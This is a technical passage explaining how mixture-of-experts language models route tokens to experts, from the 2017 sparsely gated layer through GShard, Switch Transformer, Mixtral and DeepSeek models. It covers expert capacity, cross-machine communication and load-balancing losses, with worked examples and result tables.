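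dy/ds₁ = g₁g₃(E₁ − E₃)

Raising expert 1's score moves the output towards expert 1's and away from expert 3's. If that would improve the prediction of the next word, training raises the score. The method needs k to be at least 2 because, with k = 1, the only remaining expert would have a weight of one whatever its score, and the prediction error would not train the router.

This partly solves Bengio's problem of training gates in mid-network. The router gets a useful signal without trying every combination, but the signal compares only the experts that ran. The 1991 router learned from the errors of all the experts on every case, while the 2017 router in the example above would not learn whether expert 2 or expert 4 would have done better. Shazeer and colleagues added the noise to help spread work evenly among the experts, but it also occasionally lets an expert just below the top k run,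 much as Bengio had proposed.

With top-k selection, a tiny change in a score can also swap one expert for another and abruptly change the output. This could in theory disrupt training, but Shazeer and colleagues write that they had not found it to be a problem in practice.

### Small batches and slow connections

Skipping an expert saves arithmetic but may not save much time. Before a processor can use an expert, it has to load that expert's million weights from memory, which takes as long for one word as for a thousand. Training is therefore efficient when each expert handles many words at once. If a batch contains b words and the router sends each one to k of n experts, an expert receives on average only kb/n words.

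One series of models trained on about 300,000 words at a time, split across 16 graphics processors (GPUs), so each GPU handled about 18,750 words. If 4 of 4,096 experts run on each word, each expert would receive about 18 words from one GPU's batch. Shazeer and colleagues call this the shrinking batch problem.

Their main solution was to keep one copy of each expert and send it the relevant words from all the GPUs. With d GPUs, an expert's batch grows to kbd/n, or about 293 words here. The layer's position in the model also helped, because unlike an LSTM layer, it did not need its own output for the previous word and could process all the words in a stretch of text together.

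Sharing experts in this way requires sending words between machines. Shazeer and colleagues point out that a group of GPUs may compute thousands of times faster than it can exchange data, so an expert has to do a lot of arithmetic for each number it sends or receives. Here an expert receives 512 numbers, performs about 1.05 million multiplications and returns 512 numbers, which is 1,024 multiplications for each number sent or received. This ratio equals the length of the expert's middle list, so a designer can raise it by making the experts larger. The best size for an expert therefore depends partly on the hardware, not only on how the task might divide.

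### Results at a fixed amount of computation

Shazeer and colleagues evaluated their language models by perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. Calculating it means averaging the natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next, reversing the sign and raising e to the result. A model that gave two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, the same as if it had chosen among four equally likely words each time.

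One series of models trained on ten passes through about 830 million words of news, and another on a single pass through about 100 billion words. Every model in the table ran four experts per word and used between 8.4 and 9.7 million multiplications per word. The parameter and multiplication counts exclude the layers that convert words to numbers and back.

| Experts | Parameters | Perplexity, smaller collection | Perplexity, larger collection |
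|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.4 million | 45.0 | not tested |
| 32 | 38 million | 39.7 | 40.4 |
| 256 | 273 million | 36.0 | 35.3 |
| 1,024 | 1.1 billion | 34.6 | 32.7 |
| 4,096 | 4.3 billion | 34.1 | 30.9 |
| 16,384 | 17.2 billion | not tested | 29.7 |
| 65,536 | 68.8 billion | not tested | 28.9 |
| 131,072 | 137.6 billion | not tested | 29.2 |

On the smaller collection, going from 4 experts to 4,096 multiplied the parameters by about 500 and the computation by only 1.06, and perplexity fell by 24%. Most of that drop came with the first 256 experts, which lowered perplexity by 9 points, while the next 3,840 lowered it by less than 2. On the larger collection, adding experts kept helping for longer, which fits the idea that extra capacity is more useful when there is more to learn.

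The best earlier model had reached a perplexity of 34.7 after ten passes through the smaller collection, using 151 million multiplications per word. The mixture with 4,096 experts did slightly better with 6% of that computation. Extra computation still helped, since a mixture with about the same number of parameters but 143 million multiplications per word reached 28.0.

The savings in time were smaller than these counts suggest, because the model with 4,096 experts performed 0.74 trillion operations per second on each GPU, compared with 1.07 to 1.29 trillion for the comparison models without a mixture.

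Shazeer and colleagues suggest that the decline at 131,072 experts may be due to too much sparsity, with too small a share of the layer running on each word. The amount of training per expert supports this. Over 100 billion words, the average expert in that model received about 3 million words, compared with 6 million in the model half its size and 98 million in the one with 4,096 experts. A tenth of the way through training, the largest model did worse than the model with 4,096 experts (39.8 against 38.9), but it later overtook the smaller model. This is what one would expect from Bengio's warning about rarely used parameters.

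The layer also worked for translation. An ordinary network trained on twelve language pairs at once did somewhat worse than separate networks for each pair. A single network with mixture layers beat the ordinary shared network on eleven of the twelve pairs and the separate networks on eight, with about half as much computation per word. The experts may have avoided interference between languages by dividing them up, but the gain could also have come from extra capacity, since the mixture network had 31 times as many parameters as the ordinary shared one.

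### A different decision and a different measure of success

The 2017 router chooses experts for each word instead of once per case. In a layer with 4,096 experts, one router picks 2 of 16 groups, and further routers pick 2 of the 256 experts in each chosen group. Each word therefore uses four experts, from about 128 billion possible sets of four, and a sentence of twenty words can use up to eighty different experts in a single layer. When the choice is made word by word, experts can easily specialise in the role of a word in its phrase, and one expert in the translation model did specialise in certain uses of the word "a". They are less likely to specialise in a task such as summarising a contract, which involves thousands of words of every kind.

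The experts also no longer produce complete answers. An expert's 512 output numbers go into another LSTM layer before the model assigns probabilities to words.

Finally, researchers now judge a model by how good its predictions are for a given amount of computation. An idle expert was harmless in 1991, but by this measure it wastes a million parameters. Shazeer and colleagues therefore added terms to the training objective that push the router to use all the experts about equally, whether or not the text divides into equal parts.

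## How GShard, Switch Transformer and later models spread experts across machines

A mixture with hundreds of billions of parameters doesn't fit on one chip. 600 billion parameters take up 2.4 terabytes at four bytes each. Developers therefore use expert parallelism, which means they put the experts on different machines and send each token to the machines that hold the experts chosen for it. Shazeer and colleagues had already sent words between GPUs in 2017. In *GShard* (2020), Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues at Google brought the method to transformers, with up to 2,048 experts per layer.

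GShard is a tool for splitting programs across chips. A programmer writes the model as if for one very large device and marks how to divide a few large arrays. The tool then determines which data has to move where. Lepikhin and colleagues used it to train a single model that translates 100 languages into English. In that model, experts replace the feed-forward block in every other layer, and each token goes to at most two of them.

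### One token's path through a GShard layer

The largest model ran on 2,048 cores of Google's TPU chips, and each core held one expert from every mixture layer. Each core also had a copy of the router and the attention blocks. A batch of about 4 million tokens was split across the cores, so each core started with about 2,000.

Suppose a token starts on core 7, and the experts that suit it best are on cores 300 and 1,500.

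1. *Score.* The router on core 7 scores all 2,048 experts and applies softmax. Say the top two get weights of 0.45 and 0.15. GShard sets the other weights to zero and rescales these two to 0.75 and 0.25, so that they add up to one.
2. *Reserve places.* Core 7 has only about two places at each expert, because 2,000 tokens with two choices each, spread over 2,048 experts, come to about two per expert. It gives out places for all its tokens' first choices before any second choices. To save places, it also skips some second choices at random. The chance of keeping one is twice its weight, so this token has a 50% chance of reaching core 1,500.
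3. *Dispatch.* Core 7 sends the token's hidden state to both cores. All the other cores send out their tokens at the same time, in what engineers call an all-to-all exchange.
4. *Compute.* Each expert processes all the tokens that have arrived on its core.
5. *Return.* A second all-to-all exchange brings the two outputs back to core 7.
6. *Combine.* Core 7 multiplies the outputs by 0.75 and 0.25 and adds both to the token's hidden state.

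If the token misses its second expert, the layer adds only 0.75 times the first expert's output, because GShard does not rescale the weights again.

The two exchanges take longer as the model grows. Lepikhin and colleagues timed a mixture layer together with the ordinary layer next to it, and found that the exchanges took 16% of the time with 128 experts on 128 cores and 36% with 2,048 experts on 2,048 cores. The cores are connected in a flat grid. Having 16 times as many cores multiplies both the data sent and the number of links by 16, but each piece of data has to cross about four times as many links, because the distance across a square grid grows with the square root of the number of cores. The exchanges should therefore take about four times as long, and the measured increase was 3.75 times.

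### When an expert is full

Places are limited because a TPU program has to fix the size of every array before it runs. The number of tokens an expert can process in one batch is its expert capacity. In *Switch Transformers* (2021), Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer set it with this formula:

expert capacity = (tokens in the batch / number of experts) × capacity factor

With 1,024 tokens, 8 experts, one expert per token and a capacity factor of 1.25, an even split would give each expert 128 tokens, and the capacity factor raises the limit to 160. If the router assigns 200 tokens to the same expert, that expert processes 160 of them and the other 40 overflow, so no expert in this layer processes them. Their hidden states pass unchanged to the next layer through the residual connection, which normally adds a block's input to its output.

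The other seven experts have 1,120 places for the remaining 824 tokens. The chips fill the 296 empty places with padding and process it like real tokens. A capacity factor of 1.5625 would make room for all 200 tokens at the popular expert but increase every expert's computation by 25%. Both GShard and Switch Transformer add a term to the training objective that encourages the model to spread tokens evenly across experts, and Fedus and colleagues report that typically fewer than 1% of tokens overflowed.

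Because of overflow, the router's scores don't always show which experts processed a token. GShard and Switch Transformer both fill each expert's places in token order, so a token can lose its place because of unrelated text earlier in the same batch. Anyone using routing to log the model's work would have to record which tokens each expert actually processed.

Fedus and colleagues also tried sending overflowed tokens to their second-choice expert, and to further choices if necessary, so that almost none went unprocessed. This did not improve the model. They suspect that the network learns to associate certain tokens with certain experts, and that sending a token elsewhere could make the result worse. But so few tokens overflowed that even a helpful second choice could have made little difference on average.

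### What GShard cost

The table shows Lepikhin and colleagues' models after training on about a trillion tokens. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one. The gain is relative to 100 separate models, one for each language, whose average BLEU score was 30.8. A TPU core-year is one TPU core running for a year.

| Experts per mixture layer | Layers | Parameters | TPU core-years | Gain in BLEU |
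|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 12 | 12.5 billion | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| 128 | 36 | 37.5 billion | 6.1 | 8.2 |
| 512 | 12 | 50 billion | 4.9 | 9.2 |
| 512 | 36 | 150 billion | 15.5 | 12.9 |
| 2,048 | 12 | 200 billion | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| 2,048 | 36 | 600 billion | 22.4 | 13.5 |
| None (dense) | 96 | 2.3 billion | 235.5 | 6.1 |

Making the model 16 times as large, from 37.5 to 600 billion parameters, raised the compute used only from 6 to 22 core-years. The dense model used more than ten times as much compute as the largest mixture and achieved less than half the gain. These figures are for 2020 hardware, but they show why developers took up the method.

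Part of the gap is related to depth. The dense model had 96 layers, and Lepikhin and colleagues note that splitting a very large dense model across chips leaves some chips idle while they wait for others. Adding experts also brought diminishing returns. In the 12-layer models, going from 128 to 512 experts added 3.3 points, and going from 512 to 2,048 added 1.3.

The smallest mixture and the dense model had almost the same average gain across languages, but the dense model did better on languages with little training data. Lepikhin and colleagues explain that a dense model shares all its weights between languages, so those with little data benefit from what the model learns from the others. Separating experts kept subtasks from interfering with each other in the 1991 mixtures, but it can also keep training on one language from improving results on another.

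### One expert per token

Shazeer and colleagues believed that a router could not learn unless at least two experts ran on each input, because a single expert in their layer would always have a weight of one. Switch Transformer avoids this problem by applying softmax before selecting an expert instead of after. It then picks the expert with the highest weight and multiplies that expert's output by the weight.

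With scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, expert 1 has a weight of 0.64. Only that expert runs, and the layer's output is y = 0.64 × E₁. The weight still depends on the scores, so the router can learn:

dy/ds₁ = g₁(1 − g₁)E₁ = 0.23 × E₁

If more of expert 1's output would improve the prediction, training raises the router's score for that expert. This signal is less informative than the one in the 2017 layer, where training compared the outputs of the experts that ran. The Switch router can learn that expert 1 is helping without learning whether expert 2 would have helped more.

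Fedus and colleagues tried to address this by having the router sometimes select experts other than the top one. Picking experts at random, with the weights as probabilities, made the model worse, raising its log perplexity to 1.570 from 1.471 when it always ran the top expert. Adding a little noise to the router's input gave 1.468, slightly better than always running the top expert, so they used that.

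Running one expert per token instead of two means less computation, fewer slots to reserve for tokens at each expert, and less data to send between machines. To measure the savings, Fedus and colleagues trained models with 128 experts on the same 32 TPU cores and recorded how many hours each took to reach a set quality.

| Capacity factor | Two experts per token | One expert per token |
|---|---|---|
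| 2.0 | 68.7 hours | 72.8 hours |
| 1.25 | 80.7 hours | 65.0 hours |
| 1.0 | 80.1 hours | 62.8 hours |

Using two experts was slightly faster when each expert had plenty of room. Using one was faster when room was tight, as it usually is in very large models because memory is scarce. With each router at its best setting, the one-expert router took about 9% less time than the two-expert router. T5-Large, a dense model, needed 131.1 hours.

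Switch Transformer also reduced the amount of data the cores exchanged by storing most numbers in 16 bits instead of 32. Training failed when every number had 16 bits, partly because rounding errors disrupted the router's softmax. Using 32 bits only inside the router fixed this. The model was as good as one trained entirely in 32 bits, and it processed 1,390 examples per second instead of 1,160.

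The paper is best known for two speedups in pretraining, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Both use Google's dense T5 models as the baseline:

- *Seven times faster than T5-Base.* T5-Base has 223 million parameters. A Switch model with 64 experts and the same computation per token reached its quality in a seventh of the time on the same hardware.
- *Four times faster than T5-XXL.* T5-XXL has 11 billion parameters. Switch-C, with 1.6 trillion parameters and 2,048 experts per layer, reached a given perplexity four times as fast with the same computing budget.

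The first figure somewhat overstates the mixture's advantage, because a developer with more memory and chips could also have trained a larger dense model. The 64-expert model was 2.5 times as fast as T5-Large, which does 3.5 times as much computation per token.

Faster pretraining also didn't help every task equally. Switch-XXL, a 395-billion-parameter model that does as much computation per token as T5-XXL, had trained on about half as much text when Fedus and colleagues tested it. It scored 47.5 on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 42.9 for the best earlier T5 model. On SuperGLUE, which depends more on reasoning, it scored 87.5, compared with 89.3 for T5. This fits the idea that extra parameters mostly help a model store more information.

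### From a few large experts to many small ones

*Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) returned to two experts per token. Mixtral has only eight experts in each layer. Unlike GShard, it has experts in every layer instead of every other one, and it always runs the second expert. With 13 billion active parameters, it matched or beat Llama 2 70B, a dense model from Meta, on most tests.

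Mixtral's weights were public, so people outside large companies had to consider what it takes to run such a model. Jiang and colleagues point out that computation depends on the 13 billion active parameters, but memory depends on all 47 billion. A mixture is therefore most efficient when it serves enough requests at once to keep all the experts busy. They also mention Megablocks, GPU software that lets each expert take a different number of tokens, so experts no longer need a fixed capacity and tokens don't have to skip the layer.

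With only eight or sixteen experts, each one has to handle a wide mix of text. In *DeepSeekMoE*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) saw two problems with this: each expert has to store unrelated kinds of knowledge, and several experts end up storing the same common knowledge. Their stated aim was specialisation, meaning that "each expert acquires non-overlapping and focused knowledge".

This specialisation was meant to get more out of the same number of parameters. If ten experts all store the same grammar, nine of them use space that could hold something else. Dai and colleagues judged success by how close the mixture came to a dense model that used all of its parameters on every token, which they treated as the upper limit. Storing knowledge without overlap could also help a division pass the separable test, since removing one expert would then harm only what that expert stores. But specialisation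 can serve its purpose even if nobody can name what each expert knows.

Their first change was to cut the experts into smaller pieces. Take a layer with 16 experts that runs two of them. Each expert has a long middle list of numbers, and dividing that list into four turns it into four small experts. The layer now has 64 experts and runs eight, so it stores and computes as much as before. Running all four pieces of an old expert with equal weights and adding their outputs gives the old expert's output, so nothing is lost. What changes is how many sets of experts the router can choose:

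- 2 out of 16 experts: 120 possible sets
- 8 out of 64 experts: 4,426,165,368 possible sets

The second change was to add shared experts, which run on every token. These can hold common knowledge, so the routed experts don't each need a copy. The layer adds the shared experts' outputs to the weighted outputs of the routed experts.

Dai and colleagues tested the design on models with about 2 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. The loss here is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better.

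| Model | Experts that run per token | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| GShard design | 2 of 16 | 1.867 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 1 shared and 7 of 63 small ones | 1.808 |
| GShard design, experts 1.5 times as large | 2 of 16 | 1.808 |
| Dense model with the same expert parameters | all | 1.806 |

At this small scale, the new design almost reached the limit set by the dense model, with about a sixth of the computation. A larger version, DeepSeekMoE 16B, did about as well overall as DeepSeek's dense 7B model with 40% of the computation. Both were trained on the same 2 trillion tokens. The mixture scored higher on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions (64.8 against 59.7), and lower on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects (45.0 against 48.2).

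Dai and colleagues ran two further experiments to test whether knowledge was divided among the experts as they intended. In one, they switched off the shared expert and ran an extra routed expert instead. The loss rose from 1.808 to 2.414, equivalent to a rise in perplexity from about 6 to 11. They conclude that the shared expert holds essential knowledge that the routed experts lack. The result supports this, but the model had never run without its shared expert during training, and removing any part that every token relies on might do similar damage.

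In the other experiment, the researchers blocked each token's highest-scoring routed experts, so the router had to use others. The loss rose more in DeepSeekMoE than in the GShard design with larger experts, although both had the same loss before any experts were blocked. DeepSeekMoE's routed experts were therefore harder to replace, as one would expect if their knowledge overlapped less. The experiment did not test whether each expert's knowledge forms a subject that people would recognise.

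### Why combinations matter more than single experts

When a layer runs two large experts for each token, each contributes a large part of the output. When it runs eight small ones, each does about an eighth of the work and can belong to hundreds of millions of different sets of eight. We can therefore learn little about what the layer did with a token from one expert, and much more from the full combination.

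This resembles what Bengio hoped for in 2013, when he wanted gates that could open in many combinations instead of one at a time. Having many combinations makes a large model more flexible, but it also makes a readable division harder to find. An observer could plausibly write a description for each of 64 experts, but not for each of 4.4 billion sets of experts. A researcher would have to discover much broader useful groups, such as all the sets that contain three particular experts.

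The model can't learn each combination of experts separately either. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, runs 6 of 384 routed experts in a layer, which gives about 4.3 trillion possible sets. It trained on 33 trillion tokens, so if the router used all the sets equally often, each would come up only about eight times. Each expert therefore has to learn something that is useful alongside many different combinations of other experts, and what a set does has to follow largely from what each expert in it does.

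### Limiting how many machines a token visits

Small experts create a problem for the network connecting the machines, because each token uses more of them. A token sent to eight experts may need to visit eight machines, compared with at most two for a token sent to two experts. DeepSeek-V2, which has 236 billion parameters and uses 21 billion per token, limits this traffic with device-limited routing. As Li explains, each token can choose only among the experts on a small number of devices.

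Limiting the number of machines each token can use restricts which experts can run together. Suppose 64 experts are spread evenly across eight machines, and each token uses eight experts from at most three machines. Only about 39 million of the 4.4 billion possible sets of eight meet this condition, or less than 1%. Two experts on the same machine can then run together more easily than two on different machines, whatever they have learned. When a group of experts often runs together, the reason may be that they share a subject or that they are on the same machine.

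DeepSeek later removed the limit. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a way to avoid most of the delay from sending tokens between machines by sending them during computation. The system divides a layer's experts into waves. While one wave computes, the system sends tokens to the machines that hold the next wave and returns the results of earlier waves. In general use, the model ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as it did on a strong system that did not combine these steps.

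The method only works if the computation takes at least as long as the transfer. An expert performs 6 × h × d operations per token, where h is the length of the hidden state and d is the length of the expert's middle list. Sending the hidden state to the expert takes one byte per number and returning the result takes two, for a total of 3h bytes. This gives 2d operations per byte, or 6,144 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. As in the 2017 layer, the ratio depends on the length of the middle list, so smaller experts need faster connections.

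### Current layouts

Developers have kept increasing the number of experts while running only a few for each token. Kimi K2 and gpt-oss-120b both use less than 5% of their parameters on each token. According to Li, Kimi K2's developers report that the model kept improving as they added experts while holding the number of active parameters fixed. The *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report* (2025), from Microsoft Research, describes a model that runs only one of its 96 experts and uses 2.5% of its parameters.

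The table gives figures from the developers' own reports. The last column is calculated from them and counts only the routed experts.

| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Experts per layer | Experts used per token | Possible sets per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8×7B | 2024 | 47 billion | 13 billion | 8 | 2 | 28 |
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | 2024 | 16.4 billion | 2.8 billion | 64 routed, 2 shared | 6 routed, 2 shared | 75 million |
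| Sigma-MoE-Tiny | 2025 | 20 billion | 0.5 billion | 96 | 1 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 256 routed, 1 shared | 6 routed, 1 shared | 369 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 384 routed, 1 shared | 6 routed, 1 shared | 4.3 trillion |

Mixtral and the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash have the same number of active parameters, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash has six times as many parameters in total. Its experts are much smaller, with about 25 million parameters each, compared with 176 million in Mixtral.

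Sigma-MoE-Tiny shows that a very sparse model need not have many combinations of experts. It runs only one expert per token in each layer, so the natural unit there is still a single expert. Sending tokens to experts also takes little communication, since each token's 1,536 numbers go to one expert, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Pro sends 7,168 numbers to each of six. But the design was hard to train. To keep all the experts in use, the developers had to run up to eight experts per token in the lowest layers for the first 90% of training.

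All these models have public weights. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI keep the weights of their strongest models private, so outsiders cannot count the experts in them. OpenAI's gpt-oss models are open, but their layout is not evidence of how the company builds its private ones. Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3, whose layouts appear in the first section, date from 2025. Moonshot has since released newer versions, including Kimi K2.6.

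In the first three layers of both *DeepSeek-V4* models, a fixed formula called a hash function, rather than a learned router, assigns each token in the vocabulary to its experts. The word "bank" therefore goes to the same experts in these layers whether the sentence is about rivers or loans. Anyone with the formula can predict every assignment, but the tokens sent to an expert have no meaning in common, so there is no short way to describe the expert's role.

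DeepSeek divides work by subject after pretraining, when it trains separate specialist versions of the whole model for areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. It then trains a single model to imitate all of them by learning from their outputs. People chose and named the specialists, and could test each one on its own subject. The procedure does not assign subjects to particular experts inside the final model.

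## Load balancing and what it does to specialisation

If a sparse model is trained only to predict accurately, the router tends to send most tokens to the same few experts and leave the others untrained. Developers call this routing collapse and prevent it with load balancing, which is any method that makes the experts receive similar numbers of tokens.

The best-controlled experiments suggest that load balancing also discourages experts from specialising by subject, but mainly when developers measure the balance over only a few documents at a time. Some researchers think the effect is more general. In *Seeing but Not Thinking*, for example, Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026) blame early models' lack of subject specialisation on their balancing objectives.

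### How routing collapse happens and what it costs

Eigen and colleagues describe how collapse starts. Some experts happen to do better than others on the first few training examples. Training raises the router's weights for these experts, so they learn more from later examples, which raises their weights again.

The idle experts of 1991 came from a similar feedback loop but did little harm, because every expert still ran on every case and an idle one could gain some weight if it fitted a case much better than the others. With top-k routing, an expert learns nothing from the tokens it doesn't run on, so one that is rarely chosen has little chance to improve.

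In a large model, collapse wastes memory on untrained experts that don't improve the predictions. It also wastes time when the experts are on different machines. Suppose eight machines hold one expert each and process 8,000 tokens, with one expert per token. If every expert receives 1,000 tokens, all the machines finish together. If one expert receives 3,000, the other seven machines have to wait for it, and the layer takes about three times as long. A limit on expert capacity avoids the wait but leaves some tokens unprocessed.

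Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, point out that these two problems call for different amounts of balancing. Avoiding untrained experts only requires each expert to receive a reasonable number of tokens during training, but keeping all the machines busy requires the experts to receive almost equal numbers at every step.

### From a hard limit to a balancing loss

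Eigen and colleagues prevented collapse with a hard limit. They kept a running total of the weight each expert had received during training. If an expert's total exceeded the average by more than a set margin, they gave that expert zero weight on the current example and divided its weight among the others.

Suppose four experts have totals of 40, 25, 20 and 15 after 100 examples, and the margin is 10. The average is 25, so expert 1 is 15 above it and is temporarily excluded. The average rises by a quarter with each example, so expert 1 can return after about 20 examples. Eigen and colleagues removed the limit for a final phase of training. Their experts still divided the images by the position and identity of the digit. The limit allowed this because it applied to totals over all of training, not to each small group of images.

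Shazeer and colleagues replaced the hard limit with two balancing losses, which are extra terms in the training objective that grow as the experts are used less equally. The first is based on *importance*, the sum of the weights that the router gives an expert over a batch. This loss is the squared ratio of the standard deviation of the experts' importances to their mean, so it is zero when the importances are equal. For two experts with importances of 6 and 2, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 2, so the loss is (2/4)² = 0.25.

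Experts with equal importance can still do unequal amounts of work. An expert that receives 10 words with a weight of 0.9 each has the same importance as one that receives 90 words with a weight of 0.1 each, but the second does nine times as much work. Shazeer and colleagues therefore added a *load* loss, which applies the same formula to the number of words each expert receives.

Training by small steps can't use this number directly, because a tiny change in the router usually doesn't change where any word goes. The random noise in the router's scores solves this problem. Suppose an expert scores 1.0 before noise and needs 1.2 to be among the top k. If the noise has a typical size of 1, a new random draw would put the expert in the top k about 42% of the time, so it counts as receiving 0.42 of a word. This probability changes smoothly with the score, so training can adjust it.

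Shazeer and colleagues measured the effect of the two losses by training the same 256-expert language model six times, with different weights on the losses each time.

| Weight of importance loss | Weight of load loss | Perplexity | Busiest expert's load, relative to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 39.8 | 17.80 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 35.6 | 1.47 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 35.7 | 1.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 35.6 | 1.14 |
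| 0.01 | 0.01 | 35.7 | 1.37 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 35.7 | 1.07 |

Without balancing, the model with 256 experts did no better than a balanced one with 32, which reached a perplexity of 39.7. The busiest expert in the unbalanced model processed about 28% of all words, compared with an equal share of 1.6%.

Either loss was enough to prevent this. When Shazeer and colleagues used both, raising their weights from 0.01 to 1.0 evened out the load but didn't change perplexity. Weak balancing was therefore enough to make the experts useful, and stronger balancing mainly made better use of the hardware. The experiment couldn't show whether balancing within a single document does harm, because the training data was shuffled news sentences, so every batch mixed many stories.

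### The loss in GShard and Switch Transformer

GShard and Switch Transformer use a single, simpler loss. In the form given by Fedus and colleagues, before they multiply it by a small weight, it is

balancing loss = N Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ

Here N is the number of experts and fᵢ is the fraction of the batch's tokens that the router sends to expert i. Pᵢ is the average softmax weight of expert i over all the tokens in the batch, including those that go to other experts.

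Lepikhin and colleagues explain why the formula multiplies fᵢ by Pᵢ. They wanted to minimise the average of fᵢ², which is lowest when all the fractions are equal. But fᵢ comes from counting tokens, so it is not differentiable, like the load in Shazeer's model. They therefore replaced one fᵢ with Pᵢ, which changes smoothly with the router's scores.

Using Pᵢ alone would not work well either, because the average weights can be equal even when the load is uneven. Suppose there are two experts and 100 tokens, and the router gives expert 1 a weight of 0.55 on 90 tokens and 0.05 on the other 10. Expert 1's average weight is 0.5, but it receives 90 tokens.

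The effect on a single token shows how the factors work together. Let pⱼ be the softmax weight of expert j for that token, sⱼ its score, and T the number of tokens in the batch. Treating the counts as fixed, the derivative of the loss is

d(loss)/dsⱼ = (N/T) × pⱼ × (fⱼ − Σᵢ fᵢpᵢ)

The sum is the average of the experts' token shares, weighted by this token's softmax weights. The balancing loss lowers expert j's score for the token if the expert's share is above this average, and raises it if the share is below. The formula doesn't account for the token's content or how well the expert would handle it. That information comes only from the prediction error, so the two parts of the training objective can push a score in opposite directions.

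With four experts, the loss takes these values in two simple cases:

- *Uniform use.* Every expert receives a quarter of the tokens and has an average weight of 1/4. The loss is 4 × (4 × 1/4 × 1/4) = 1.
- *Collapse.* Expert 1 receives all the tokens and has an average weight of 0.7. The loss is 4 × (1 × 0.7) = 2.8, because the other experts' fractions are zero.

Multiplying by N keeps the loss at 1 under uniform use, regardless of the number of experts. The loss can also equal 1 when the load is uneven. In the example with 90 and 10 tokens, it is 2 × (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 1, but its derivative still pushes tokens away from expert 1.

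Fedus and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 down to 0.00001 for this loss and chose 0.01, which they found balanced the load quickly without interfering with the main training objective.

### When balancing penalises division by domain

Suppose a layer with four experts has divided its work by domain. Experts 1 and 2 share the code tokens equally, and experts 3 and 4 share the prose tokens. The router sends each token to one expert and gives that expert nearly all the weight, so each expert's average weight is about equal to the fraction of tokens it receives.

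| Batch | Fraction of tokens for experts 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Balancing loss |
|---|---|---|
| Half code and half prose | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1 |
| One code document | 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 | 2 |
| One prose document | 0, 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 2 |

The router behaves the same way in all three rows. Its division of tokens is perfectly balanced over the mixed batch. But when balance is measured one document at a time, half the experts always look idle, so training pushes some code tokens towards the prose experts and some prose tokens towards the code experts.

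Dividing tokens among experts avoids this penalty only if each document uses all the experts about equally. Dividing them by form or grammatical role can come close, since most documents mix forms and roles. Balancing over single documents therefore favours the kind of specialisation that is least useful for identifying which task a model is working on.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the general problem in *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training*. The usual measures of imbalance are curved functions, such as a sum of squares, so averaging them over many small batches does not give the imbalance of the data as a whole. In the table, the average loss over the two documents is 2, but the loss for both together is 1. Chen and colleagues correct this by replacing the current batch's token fractions with values calculated from a running average of the router's weights. The running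 average resembles Eigen's running totals but counts recent batches more heavily.

### Balancing over a wider batch

Narrow balancing was common because of the way large models are trained. The model's weights change once per *global batch*, which may contain hundreds or thousands of text sequences. Each machine processes a small piece of that batch, called a *micro-batch*. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, found that most public training software computed the balancing loss separately for each micro-batch and then averaged the results. GShard had already computed its loss separately for groups of tokens. Developers often fill a micro-batch with text from a single domain.

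Qiu and colleagues, most of them from Alibaba's Qwen team, fixed this by adding up the token counts across machines before computing the loss. This requires little communication, since each machine sends only one number per expert. If a developer has too few machines to process the global batch at once, the software can accumulate the counts over successive micro-batches.

They compared narrow and wide balancing in models of three sizes. The perplexities are averages over several kinds of text.

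| Total and active parameters | Training tokens | Sequences balanced together | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion, 0.6 billion | 120 billion | 4 | 8.167 | 41.6 |
| | | 32 | 8.062 | 42.1 |
| | | 512 | 8.038 | 43.5 |
| 15 billion, 2.54 billion | 400 billion | 16 | 5.778 | 60.0 |
| | | 512 | 5.603 | 60.8 |
| 43 billion, 6.6 billion | 120 billion | 8 | 5.862 | 55.0 |
| | | 128 | 5.779 | 57.3 |

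Balancing the load across more sequences improved every model. In the smallest model, going from 2 to 8 sequences helped more than running six experts per token instead of four, although the extra experts take much more computation.

A global batch is both larger and more varied than a micro-batch. To separate these two effects, Qiu and colleagues computed the expert counts from a random sample of the global batch with only as many tokens as a micro-batch. The perplexity was 8.041, almost the same as with full global balancing (8.038) and well below micro-batch balancing (8.167). The benefit therefore came from the variety of the text, not the number of tokens.

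Weakening the narrow loss recovered only part of the gain from wide balancing. Halving its weight lowered perplexity from 8.167 to 8.154, and cutting it to an eighth gave 8.159. Switching to wide balancing after 10,000 steps of a 100,000-step run gave about half the benefit of using it from the start. Qiu and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that routing settles early in training.

Qiu and colleagues also recorded how often each expert ran on held-out code, mathematics and English literature. With micro-batch balancing, no expert ran on more than 15% of the tokens in any of these domains. With global balancing, many experts ran on more than 20% of the mathematics tokens. Several Chinese domains, including law and literature, shared many of their most-used experts, while code used almost entirely different ones.

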